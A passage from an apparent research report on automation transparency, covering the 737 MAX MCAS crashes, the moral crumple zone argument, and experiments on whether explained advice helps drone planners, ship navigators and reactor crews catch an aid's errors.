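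About eight minutes after the first nose-down movement, the captain handed over control without mentioning that the plane needed constant trimming. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (46 kilograms) of force but used the trim switches too briefly. The recording ended one minute after the first officer took control.

The Ethiopian pilots had more information than the Lion Air pilots. On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered an addition to the flight manual. According to the NTSB's summary, the new text explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and increasing forces on the column. It instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. The addition did not describe the mechanism, but it contained the information the Lion Air pilots had most needed.

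On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane failed immediately after take-off, according to the transport minister's account of the final report in ENA (2022). Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. Three seconds later the captain partly corrected the movement, and five seconds after that the stabiliser moved again. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the recorded data indicate that they used them.

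The crew had therefore found the remedy, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. According to the early Ethiopian findings that KNKT summarises, the crew confirmed that manual trim was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that someone had restored the power. Five seconds later the automatic nose-down trim returned, and the aircraft began its final dive.

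### The missing alert

An "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have pointed towards the faulty vane. Boeing intended it to appear on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for ten seconds. A software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which only about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not, so the alert never appeared. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

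The alert might not have saved Lion Air 610 once it was in the air. Its procedure listed possible airspeed and altitude errors but no actions for the pilots to take, and the message would not have mentioned the stabiliser. The alert would probably have been more useful on the ground. KNKT thinks the previous crew would most likely have entered it in the log, and that the repair procedure for it would have found the bad vane. The engineer in Jakarta released the aircraft about three and a half hours after the previous flight landed, whereas the pilots of Lion Air 610 had just over nine minutes from the first automatic trim movement to the end of the recording.

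### What a transparent display could have added

A display built on the three levels of the SAT model would have given the pilots more information than this alert. It could have shown that MCAS was trimming the nose down, that it was doing so because the left vane read high with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and that it would start again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches. It would also have needed to show both vane readings next to the airspeed and pitch so that the pilots could verify this. On Lion Air 610, the nose was roughly level and the speed fairly high, which contradicted the stall warning. The pilots had this evidence in the cockpit but had to put it together themselves while the control column was shaking.

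If the pilots had known when MCAS could operate, they would have had another option, because it could not operate with the flaps down. KNKT tested this in a simulator. Crews given the same false reading kept the flaps in the take-off position, completed the checklists and returned to land without significant difficulty. Flaps have a speed limit, so this would not have worked at every moment of the real flights, but Lion Air 610 flew with them down for almost two minutes.

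Such a display would probably have helped the Lion Air crew. The captain was already controlling the aircraft and could have told the first officer what to expect. But the message would have competed for the crew's attention with the stick shaker, several other warnings and eight heading changes from air traffic control. The NTSB recommended diagnostic tools that make failures clearer and help pilots see which action to take first, rather than simply more information.

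The Ethiopian crew needed less information. They had already identified the switches, and the most useful addition might have been an instruction to return the stabiliser to neutral before cutting the power. After that, a pilot might understand the fault fully and still lack the strength to correct it. In KNKT's simulator tests, one participant described the column as "too heavy" after two full MCAS activations without corrective trim.

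Boeing's own tests had not reproduced these conditions. In a simulator, its pilots experienced the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, but not the stick shaker or the disagreement messages that a false vane reading also produces. The tests therefore did not show whether pilots could pick out the movement among the other symptoms. On the basis of these tests, Boeing assumed that crews would quickly recognise the movement and respond. It rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". US rules already required alerts to help crews identify a problem and choose the right action, even when several alerts occurred together. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of multiple alerts.

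After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS itself as well as the manuals. According to Boeing, the redesigned system turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can override it with the control column. These changes protect even pilots who have never heard of MCAS. They were probably a better first remedy than any display for a fault this fast and dangerous.

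### Other causes

The missing information was only part of the explanation. Investigators of the Lion Air crash found a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The replacement vane caused the false reading on both Lion Air flights. The engineer who installed it did not record the installation test results, and later gave investigators photographs that turned out not to show the test on the accident aircraft.

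KNKT also criticised the crew's performance. The first officer did not carry out the first steps of the airspeed checklist, which pilots are supposed to know by heart, and had a record of difficulties with aircraft handling. The two pilots became absorbed in separate tasks. Neither declared an emergency, though doing so would have led the controller to give them fewer instructions. Better information about MCAS would not have corrected all of these problems, but it might have made some of them matter less.

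The causes of the Ethiopian crash are more disputed. Ethiopia's final report focused solely on MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. US and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2022) released its comments after the Ethiopian authorities left them out of the final report. It objected mainly that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB (2023) later objected to several findings as well. How much the crew's handling contributed remains unresolved, but there is no dispute that MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false data.

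### Who answered for the crashes

Investigators used the flight recorders to reconstruct MCAS's behaviour second by second, but the recorders did not capture everything. For example, they do not record one of the warning lights that the Lion Air 043 captain reported.

KNKT investigated to improve safety and warned readers not to take its report as assigning blame or liability, which was a matter for the courts. In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading it about MCAS, so the case directly concerned the missing information. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that a judge dropped the case before trial in November 2025 at the authorities' request, despite disagreeing with them. Wicho thought Boeing had probably escaped a trial for good.

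In one of the separate civil cases, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Damages make a company pay for the harm, but they do not necessarily establish who at the company decided what pilots should know.

### The moral crumple zone

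A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology, by absorbing the blame when it fails. The operator may have had little control over what happened but was the last person to touch the controls. US aviation rules encourage this by making the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft, however much of the flying is automated.

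Elish's main examples involve operators who had poor or confusing information. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. They had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level and relied on the level in a separate tank, which stayed full. On Air France 447 in 2009, a pilot raised the nose after ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the aircraft stalled. The angle of attack became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. News coverage of both accidents nevertheless focused on human error.

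The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction except from patients' reports of pain, whereas the Air France pilots had enough information to react.

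This suggests that giving operators more information may make it easier to blame them. Three accidents are too few to establish this, and they differed in other ways. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The 737 MAX doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since Boeing faced much of the legal pressure.

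The worry still applies to the period between the two crashes. Nobody could reasonably expect the Lion Air pilots to diagnose a system that their manuals left out. After the FAA's directive, people could say that pilots knew what to do, even though the stabiliser could still move against them and the remedy was hard to carry out once the aircraft was badly out of trim. The NTSB's request for more attention to human performance was not necessarily an attempt to shift blame, because investigators also study pilots' responses to find design defects. The NTSB's 2019 report had used the crews' responses to criticise Boeing's assumptions.

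Giving operators more information spares them unfair blame only if they can use it in time. Investigators can test this by giving other trained crews the same manual, warnings and control forces in a simulator. If most of those crews recover, it is more reasonable to ask why the original pilots did not. If most of them also lose control, the directive gave the manufacturer and the regulator a defence without giving the pilots a workable way to save the aircraft.

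## Uninhabited-vehicle planning: showing the reasons for advice that may be wrong

Psychologists test the effect of explaining advice by giving the same people hundreds of recommendations, some with detailed reasons and some without, and counting how much right and wrong advice they accept. They use simpler decisions than those the crew of Lion Air 610 faced, because nobody can repeat that flight with a better display to see whether the crew recovers. Many of these experiments involve uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and robot boats. A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of them on nearly the same task, with displays designed in consultation with Australian defence specialists.

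### The task

The participant sits at a single monitor and sends one of two vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has three scores: how long it would take to get there, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better on all three. Percentages on the screen show how much each score matters for the mission. Four symbols on a map stand for conditions such as rain or traffic. A symbol changes one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount, but only if it is on the vehicle's path. A text window lists the same conditions.

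A planning aid called the Recommender uses this information to recommend one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts it or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants had 25 seconds to decide, and after each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right. The researchers told them that the aid was only reasonably reliable. It gave wrong advice on a quarter of the missions because it missed a relevant condition, miscalculated the effect of one, or both.

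The less detailed display shows only how much weight the aid gave each score. The more detailed one also shows which vehicle the aid rated better on each score, and three bar graphs of its calculations. Each condition the aid took into account appears as a symbol above a bar, with the number the aid added or subtracted. In terms of the SAT model, the first display roughly covers goals, and the second adds reasons and projected outcomes.

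Both displays leave the map and the list of conditions on the screen, so participants, like the water-plant operator with a test kit, always have the evidence they need to check the advice. The detailed display changes how much work the check takes.

### A mission with a missing symbol

Suppose a mission puts 80 per cent of the weight on travel time and 10 per cent on each of the other scores. The drone has a travel time of 20 and the ground vehicle 24. A wind symbol on the drone's path adds 8 to its time, making it 28, so the quicker ground vehicle is the right choice. A traffic symbol on the ground vehicle's path adds 3 to its fuel score, which matters little because fuel has only 10 per cent of the weight. The other two symbols lie off both paths.

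The aid misses the wind. It compares 20 with 24 and recommends the drone.

On the less detailed display, the largest row of the table is for travel time, which is correct, so nothing in that row reveals the mistake. To catch it, the participant has to find the wind symbol on the map, add 8 to 20 and compare the result with 24.

On the detailed display, the travel-time graph has a bar of 20 for the drone and one of 24 for the ground vehicle. The fuel graph includes the traffic symbol, but no wind symbol appears above the drone's bar. A participant who compares the map with the graphs can see that the wind symbol is missing and that the omission affects the score that matters most.

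A participant who looks only at the graphs sees that the drone has the shorter bar, that a green outline marks it as the better vehicle, and that the calculation adds up. This person could explain why the aid chose the drone but would still send the wrong vehicle. The detailed display makes the error easier to find for participants who look back at the map, but it may make the advice more convincing to those who rely on the graphs alone.

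Advice can contain an error and still be right. If the wind added only 2, the drone would still be quicker, at 22. The researchers built harmless errors like this into a tenth of the missions on which the advice was right, so that participants could not rely on choosing Plan B whenever they noticed an error.

### Sensitivity and bias

Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, which is one minus the correct rejection rate. Signal detection theory combines these into two measures:

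d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, measures whether the person leans towards accepting or rejecting advice. It is negative when they lean towards accepting, and zero when the share of right advice they reject equals the share of wrong advice they accept.

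An operator's d′ can increase without the operator catching more errors. The table shows two ways a new display might help an invented operator who receives 300 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.29 | −0.39 | 255 of 300 | 60 of 100 |
| New display: more right advice accepted | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.66 | −0.58 | 276 of 300 | 60 of 100 |
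| New display: less wrong advice accepted | 0.85 | 0.27 | 1.65 | −0.21 | 255 of 300 | 73 of 100 |

Both new displays raise d′ by almost the same amount, but only one helps the operator catch more errors. The other also makes the operator more inclined to agree, which cancels out the benefit of better discrimination when the advice is wrong. If the bias towards agreeing had stayed at −0.39, a d′ of 1.66 would have meant accepting only about 33 of the 100 wrong recommendations.

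Accepting more right advice is still an improvement, and it may be all that matters where both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In safety-critical work they often aren't: rejecting a good route might waste ten minutes of fuel, while accepting a bad one might lose the vehicle. A designer who needs the operator to stop bad decisions should therefore look directly at the correct rejection rate.

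### What the detailed display changed

In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 100 missions with each display. The averages were close to the pattern in the middle row of the invented table.

| Average result | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
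| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Perceived workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(The d′ and c values are averages of participants' scores, so they differ somewhat from what the formulas give for the average rates.)

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in how often people rejected wrong advice. Across 100 missions, the detailed display led people to accept three or four more of the 75 correct recommendations, but they still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. They also decided faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the aid more, although it was equally reliable with both displays.

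The participants first practised choosing vehicles without advice, and picked the right one on about 83 per cent of those missions. When the aid later gave them wrong advice, they picked the right one only 72 or 73 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because practice lasted only 20 missions and the missions with wrong advice may have been harder. But it suggests that wrong advice sometimes led people to a worse choice than they would have made alone, and that seeing the reasons did little to prevent this.

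### Telling people how confident the aid is

An obvious addition is a warning when the advice is more likely to be wrong. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation came with a label describing the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained meant 90 or 60 per cent. The labels were accurate, since 5 of every 50 recommendations marked "highly" confident were wrong, compared with 20 of every 50 marked "somewhat".

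Students who saw the confidence labels did no better overall than students who did not, although they did use the labels. They rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice labelled somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled highly confident. They also accepted less correct advice at the lower confidence level, 87 per cent against 91. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the detailed display did not change this.

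Part of the explanation may be that neither label was a reason to reject the advice outright. Someone who cannot check a recommendation that has a 60 per cent chance of being right should still accept it, since the alternative has only a 40 per cent chance. The label could help only by showing people which advice to check more carefully. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. The low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could improve their results by doing the opposite, and some reported that they did. Doing so also led them to reject low-confidence advice that was right.

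In the vehicle experiment, the researchers assigned the labels to match the error rates. A real aid would have to estimate its own confidence, which is hardest for mistakes like the one in the example above, because an aid that does not account for the wind has no data that would lower its confidence in the drone.

### With and without a recommendation

The detailed display combines information about the vehicles with a recommendation that the information supports. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They divided 142 students into three groups. One saw no extra information, one saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and one saw the scores with the calculations behind them. Everyone completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommended vehicle was right 82.5 per cent of the time, and participants had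 a full minute to decide.

After choosing a vehicle, the two groups with extra information had three seconds to report whether that information had been accurate. Their answers test verification more directly than their choices do, because a person can choose the right vehicle without noticing an error.

Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85 to 89 per cent and made the choices slightly faster. But they reduced the share of correct judgements about the information from 94 to 93 per cent. The drop was statistically significant but amounted to less than one mission in 60. The score combines two mistakes, missing false information and calling accurate information false, so it does not show which became more common.

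Both scores were high, which may be more informative than the difference between them. The information was false on roughly a third of the missions, so someone who always answered "accurate" would have scored about two-thirds. Even if every mistake at 93 per cent had been a missed error, people would have noticed nearly four in five of the false displays. These students evidently could find errors when they had a minute to look and knew they would be asked about accuracy. A designer who wants operators to verify advice might give them the same time and warning. However, the experiment had no comparison group without the question, so it cannot show how much the question helped.

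Extra information helped people choose better when they also had a recommendation, but not when they had none. Gegoff and colleagues had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation. The difference between the two effects was not itself significant, so the result is weak evidence that information needs a recommendation to be useful. It does count against simply removing the recommendation and letting people work from the information alone.

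### Letting people choose the detail

People may be more likely to read an explanation if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants worked through some missions with the less detailed display, some with the more detailed one, and some with a choice between the two.

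In the first experiment, 73 students asked for the detailed display on 39 per cent of the missions where they had a choice, even though it took no extra time and added no clutter. Twelve never asked for it and four always did. The students tended to choose it for missions they had rated as difficult. The possible loss made no clear difference to how often they asked. They did so on 40 per cent of missions labelled high-risk and 37 per cent of those labelled low-risk, although mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus.

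Having the choice did not make people's use of the advice more accurate. The detailed display didn't improve sensitivity in this experiment either. It raised the hit rate from 88 to 92 per cent, but people also became more inclined to agree with the advice. If anything, they rejected wrong advice most often with the less detailed display.

Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the first experiment's design was partly to blame. They had mixed the two displays within one block of missions, which may have kept people from developing a routine, and had shown the conditions for six seconds before the advice appeared. The second experiment, with 88 students, removed both features. Students now chose the detailed display on 43 per cent of missions. When they could choose, they accepted more right advice and trusted the aid more than when they had only the less detailed display, but they were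 no better at telling right advice from wrong than when they had either display alone.

The same paper pools these two experiments with four earlier ones from the group. On average, the detailed display increased hits, sensitivity and the tendency to agree, and it sped up correct decisions, but it did not increase correct rejections. The 2024 result is therefore typical for this task.

### Earlier experiments and a contrary result

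The first tests of the SAT levels measured understanding more than verification. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot that accompanied soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw the hazards and safer areas around it, and a third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. On four questions that all the groups could answer from their displays, they averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent respectively.

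The displays made a large difference to one further question, which asked why the robot had lost a resource such as battery power. The group that saw only the status answered correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 86 and 79 per cent for the other groups. But the status display did not show the hazards that caused the losses. The result confirms that people cannot report a reason they have not been shown, which is weak support for a theory of display design. Bhaskara reviews a later experiment with the same robot, in which adding projected outcomes did improve students' comprehension and predictions. Adding information about uncertainty as well brought no further gain.

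*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the most encouraging evidence on verification. Participants chose between two plans for a group of uninhabited vehicles. According to Bhaskara, adding the aid's reasons raised the hit rate by 11 points to 87 per cent, and adding statements of uncertainty, such as a warning that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, raised it to 89. Correct rejections rose by 12 points to 67 per cent with the reasons, and to 81 per cent when the statements of uncertainty were added.

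One possible explanation for why people caught more errors here but not in Western Australia is that Mercado and colleagues always gave accurate supporting information, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants could use the reasons as evidence against the plan. In the Western Australian task, the bar graphs reproduce the aid's mistakes, and the evidence against them is elsewhere on the screen. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the favourable result applies to systems that produce wrong recommendations from correct information, and much less to systems that work from incorrect information, as MCAS did when its vane failed.

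Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a base-defence task with a mixed team of vehicles. The 2024 paper lists this study among those in which more information helped people use advice more accurately without slowing them down. In a 2016 report by Stowers and others, the fullest display, which included uncertainty, had the highest hit rate but the lowest usability score. The report left out the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were more than chance.

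Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and others in which participants decided whether to reroute a convoy on an aid's advice. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the aid gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. Adding the time when the information was reported undid this benefit, even though knowing a report's age should help people judge it.

The contrary result comes from a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and others. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that greater transparency in that experiment made participants agree with the aid more often, reject less of its wrong advice and become less able to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. The extra detail made them worse at catching errors, whereas in the later experiments it only failed to help.

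### When checking seems worth the effort

The Western Australian group explains these results with theories of how people supervise machines. On this account, people look at information, and think about it carefully, to the extent that they expect it to be worth the trouble. For a recommendation, a simple inequality captures the idea. A person checks when

p × q × L > C

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss that the person would avoid by catching the error, and C is the cost of checking in time and effort. All four are the person's own estimates, which may be badly off.

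Suppose choosing the wrong vehicle loses 10 points, a check takes effort worth 1 point, and a check finds 80 per cent of errors. If the aid's confidence is 60 per cent, the probability of error, p, is 0.4 and the expected benefit of checking is 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 points, so checking is worthwhile. If the aid's confidence is 90 per cent, p is 0.1 and the expected benefit is 0.8 points, so checking isn't worthwhile. This fits the finding that students caught fewer of the errors that came with a "highly confident" label.

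The inequality also suggests why a detailed display can have mixed effects. It lowers C, because comparing symbols is easier than redoing the sum. But a neat calculation is reassuring, so it may also lower people's estimate of p. If that estimate falls far enough, people check less even though checking is easier. They would then decide faster, trust the aid more and agree with it more often, as participants did in the 2024 study.

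Several other findings support this account. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment on the same task in which researchers varied how often the aid was right and told participants its reliability beforehand. The 2024 paper reports that the detailed display helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied L by giving some mistakes worse consequences. When the consequences were worse, people checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice.

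The evidence on L is inconsistent, though. Tatasciore and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way and found no effect on correct rejections or on the demand for detail. They doubt this was because participants failed to take the risk seriously, since the method had worked before.

Reminding people to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the aid was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This instruction did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but the detailed display did. This result is consistent with the account, since an instruction does not make checking easier or more rewarding. But the instruction might have raised people's estimate of p, in which case the account would have predicted some improvement.

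People may instead have checked and missed the error. Noticing that a symbol is missing is harder than noticing one that is wrong, and 25 seconds is not long. Accept-or-reject decisions don't show whether someone never looked at the map or looked and missed the wind. Both Tatasciore and colleagues and Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking people's eyes, or hiding information until they uncover it, to find out which happened. If people aren't looking, designers need to give them a reason to look. If they look but miss the error, a better display might list every condition on the map and mark the ones that the aid left out, provided some other system could detect them.

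### How far the results reach

Nearly all the participants in the Western Australian experiments were students working for course credit and a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars, with an hour or less of training. Their inexperience may have hidden some of the benefit of detail. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the detailed display made no difference to sensitivity among people who used it in their first block of missions, but improved it among people who used it in their last. Operators who work with the same display for years might develop quick ways of comparing it with the map, or they might equally get into the habit of accepting the advice.

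The pooled analysis cannot settle this, because all six experiments used very similar tasks, displays and participants. Their agreement makes it likely that the pattern is real for this task, but is much weaker evidence that it would hold for a different display or job. The task was also simpler than the real one. In the 2024 experiment, participants had nothing else to do and learned the right answer after every mission. Operators in the field may not learn it for days, if at all. An earlier experiment in the series added other tasks. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, these made people use the advice less accurately, and the detailed display did not prevent this.

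Having only two vehicles also made errors easier to correct. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right, so a participant who suspected the advice was wrong could reject it and be sure of the correct answer. An operator with twenty possible routes could reject a bad one and pick another that was just as bad. The map was also always accurate, whereas the water plant's clogged analyser would mislead both the operator and the AI.

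The aids were also wrong unusually often, on 17.5 to 25 per cent of missions. The researchers needed enough errors to measure, but nobody would knowingly let such a system plan dangerous work without close supervision. If an aid erred once in a thousand recommendations, and a check still had an 80 per cent chance of finding an error, checking would be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than 1,250 times as bad as the effort of a check. An operator who has seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row may think errors are even rarer than that. If the expected-value account is correct, people using a very reliable aid would catch a smaller share of its errors than these students did.

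## Ship navigation and reactor control: results from students and professionals

Navigators and reactor operators have years of practice, whereas the students in the vehicle experiments had an hour or less of training, so the professionals might make better use of an explanation or need it less. Researchers have tested transparent displays with both professions, but have mostly measured understanding, perceived workload and response time. For ships, the figures on how often people accept right and wrong advice come from students.

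### Students with a collision-avoidance aid

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had psychology students steer a simulated ship while another ship approached. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a wide turn, a narrow turn or neither. Students could not change the ship's speed or revise the turn afterwards. Each of the 40 encounters ended with a score.

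Under the international rules that the students learned first, the ship that has the other on its right gives way, usually by turning right and passing behind. Turning right was not always the best choice in the simulation. Caskade gave each possible turn three penalties between 0 and 1, for how close the ships would pass, how far the student's ship would leave its course, and whether the turn broke the rule. It recommended the turn with the lower total. Suppose a right turn scores 0.9 for distance, 0.7 for course and 0 for the rule, while a left turn scores 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The totals are 1.6 and 1.4, so Caskade recommends turning left, even though that breaks the rule.

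An earlier version of Caskade did not include the rule, and students often refused its advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues added the rule to the calculation and told students that Caskade used it, but not how Caskade scored the turns. Transparency here meant a general explanation in advance, with nothing extra on the screen.

In the first experiment, with 72 students, Caskade was right on 28 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. When its advice was correct, students followed 82 per cent of its recommendations to turn right and 61 per cent of those to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61 per cent with 48 per cent in the earlier study and conclude that the explanation made students more willing to follow the aid.

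The comparison is weak because it is between two experiments with different students. The aid had also changed, and no group used the new version without the explanation, so the students may have responded to better advice or to knowing more about it. The earlier compliance rate is also uncertain. The paper's introduction gives compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier study as 63 per cent, which would mean that it had not risen, though the two figures may cover different sets of encounters.

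The effect on safety is also unclear. When students followed correct turning advice, the ships passed about 61 pixels apart on average, compared with 32 when they rejected it. Pharmer and colleagues conclude in one part of the paper that safety was better than in the earlier study, but in their general discussion they say that passing distances were equivalent and that their hypothesis about safety was not confirmed.

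The students were very poor at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 72 per cent of the correct turning advice and 68 per cent of the wrong advice. These averages give a d′ of about 0.1, compared with about 2 in the 2024 vehicle experiment, though the figure is rough because each student received only four wrong recommendations. The poor result isn't surprising, since the students had little to check the advice against. The vehicle students could compare the aid's calculations with a map, but these students had eight seconds to project the paths of two moving ships, and some of the paths were curved. Knowing that Caskade uses passing distance does not show whether its estimate of that distance is correct.

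### Adding a confidence figure

In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. Pharmer and colleagues made the aid err more often on difficult encounters, where turning left or right led to similar passing distances, and set its confidence lower for those encounters.

| Encounter | Wrong recommendations | Confidence shown | Advice accepted (both groups) |
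|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 of 9 | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 3 of 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 5 of 12 | 65–69% | 64% |

The confidence figures brought no measurable benefit. Students who saw them accepted 76 per cent of correct turning advice and 61 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 75 and 51 per cent for students who did not. The ten-point difference for wrong advice favoured the group without the figures, but it was not statistically significant. Trust and passing distances did not differ reliably between the groups either.

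One reason may be that the confidence figures understated how much the aid's reliability varied. The aid was right on every easy encounter and on 7 of the 12 difficult ones, a gap of 42 percentage points, but the figures differed by only about ten points. As in the vehicle experiment, even the lowest figure gave students no reason to reject advice they could not check. The figures may also have been redundant, since both groups accepted less advice on difficult encounters. Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from the scores that Caskade made more mistakes on those encounters.

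When the advice in this experiment was wrong, students who followed it passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while students who rejected it passed only about 21 pixels away. Taken literally, this means that rejecting wrong advice was more dangerous than following it. This may be partly because "wrong" referred to a combined score for safety, efficiency and the rule, so a wrong turn could still be a wide one. The paper's table may also have the two rows swapped. Until someone resolves this, the acceptance rates are better evidence than the distances.

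### Professional navigators

Shipping companies are developing vessels that can sail with few or no crew, supervised by people on shore. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two roles for these supervisors. A backup operator follows the ship's situation and decides whether to take control, while a passive operator stands by until the system asks for help. Both may have to work out quickly what the ship is about to do, without a direct view from the bridge.

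Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested displays for this kind of supervision on 34 professional navigators. According to the dissertation that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know to avoid a collision, and then developed the displays in workshops with five.

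The navigators had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. A review from the same group, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), suggests that such a display could draw boxes around the objects the system has detected, label their type, mark those that pose a collision risk, and show the possible courses with the best one highlighted.

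More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic raised their workload and slowed them down whichever display they had. It also reduced their awareness, except at the second of Endsley's three levels, comprehension, where greater transparency cancelled out the effect and navigators could still follow the system's reasoning.

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care with time-critical uses. The delay matters more the later the operator becomes involved. Two ships that meet head-on, each at 15 knots, approach each other at 30 knots. If the system alerts the operator when the ships are six nautical miles apart, the operator has 12 minutes, and a few more seconds of reading make little difference.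 At half a nautical mile, the operator has one minute to understand the problem and turn a ship that responds slowly.

These results are good evidence that professionals can understand an autonomous ship better when they see its reasoning, but they are not evidence about whether professionals can check that reasoning. Suppose the system plans to pass behind a ferry because it predicts that the ferry will hold its course. A navigator who reads this can explain the plan, but the plan will fail if the ferry has begun to turn. Seeing the input data would probably help most with checking, because the navigator could compare the system's recorded heading for the ferry with an independent source, such as a camera.

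### Reactor crews

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments in which licensed crews operated a simulated nuclear power plant. The first two covered automation of individual parts of the plant, including controllers, automatic protections and interlocks (which block an action until it is safe). The third covered a software agent that carried out operating procedures for the whole plant.

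The new displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned. Crews also had screens for monitoring the controllers in detail, and messages about what the automation was doing. According to the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this information responded faster to disturbances, noticed more abnormal readings and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also found the work less complex.

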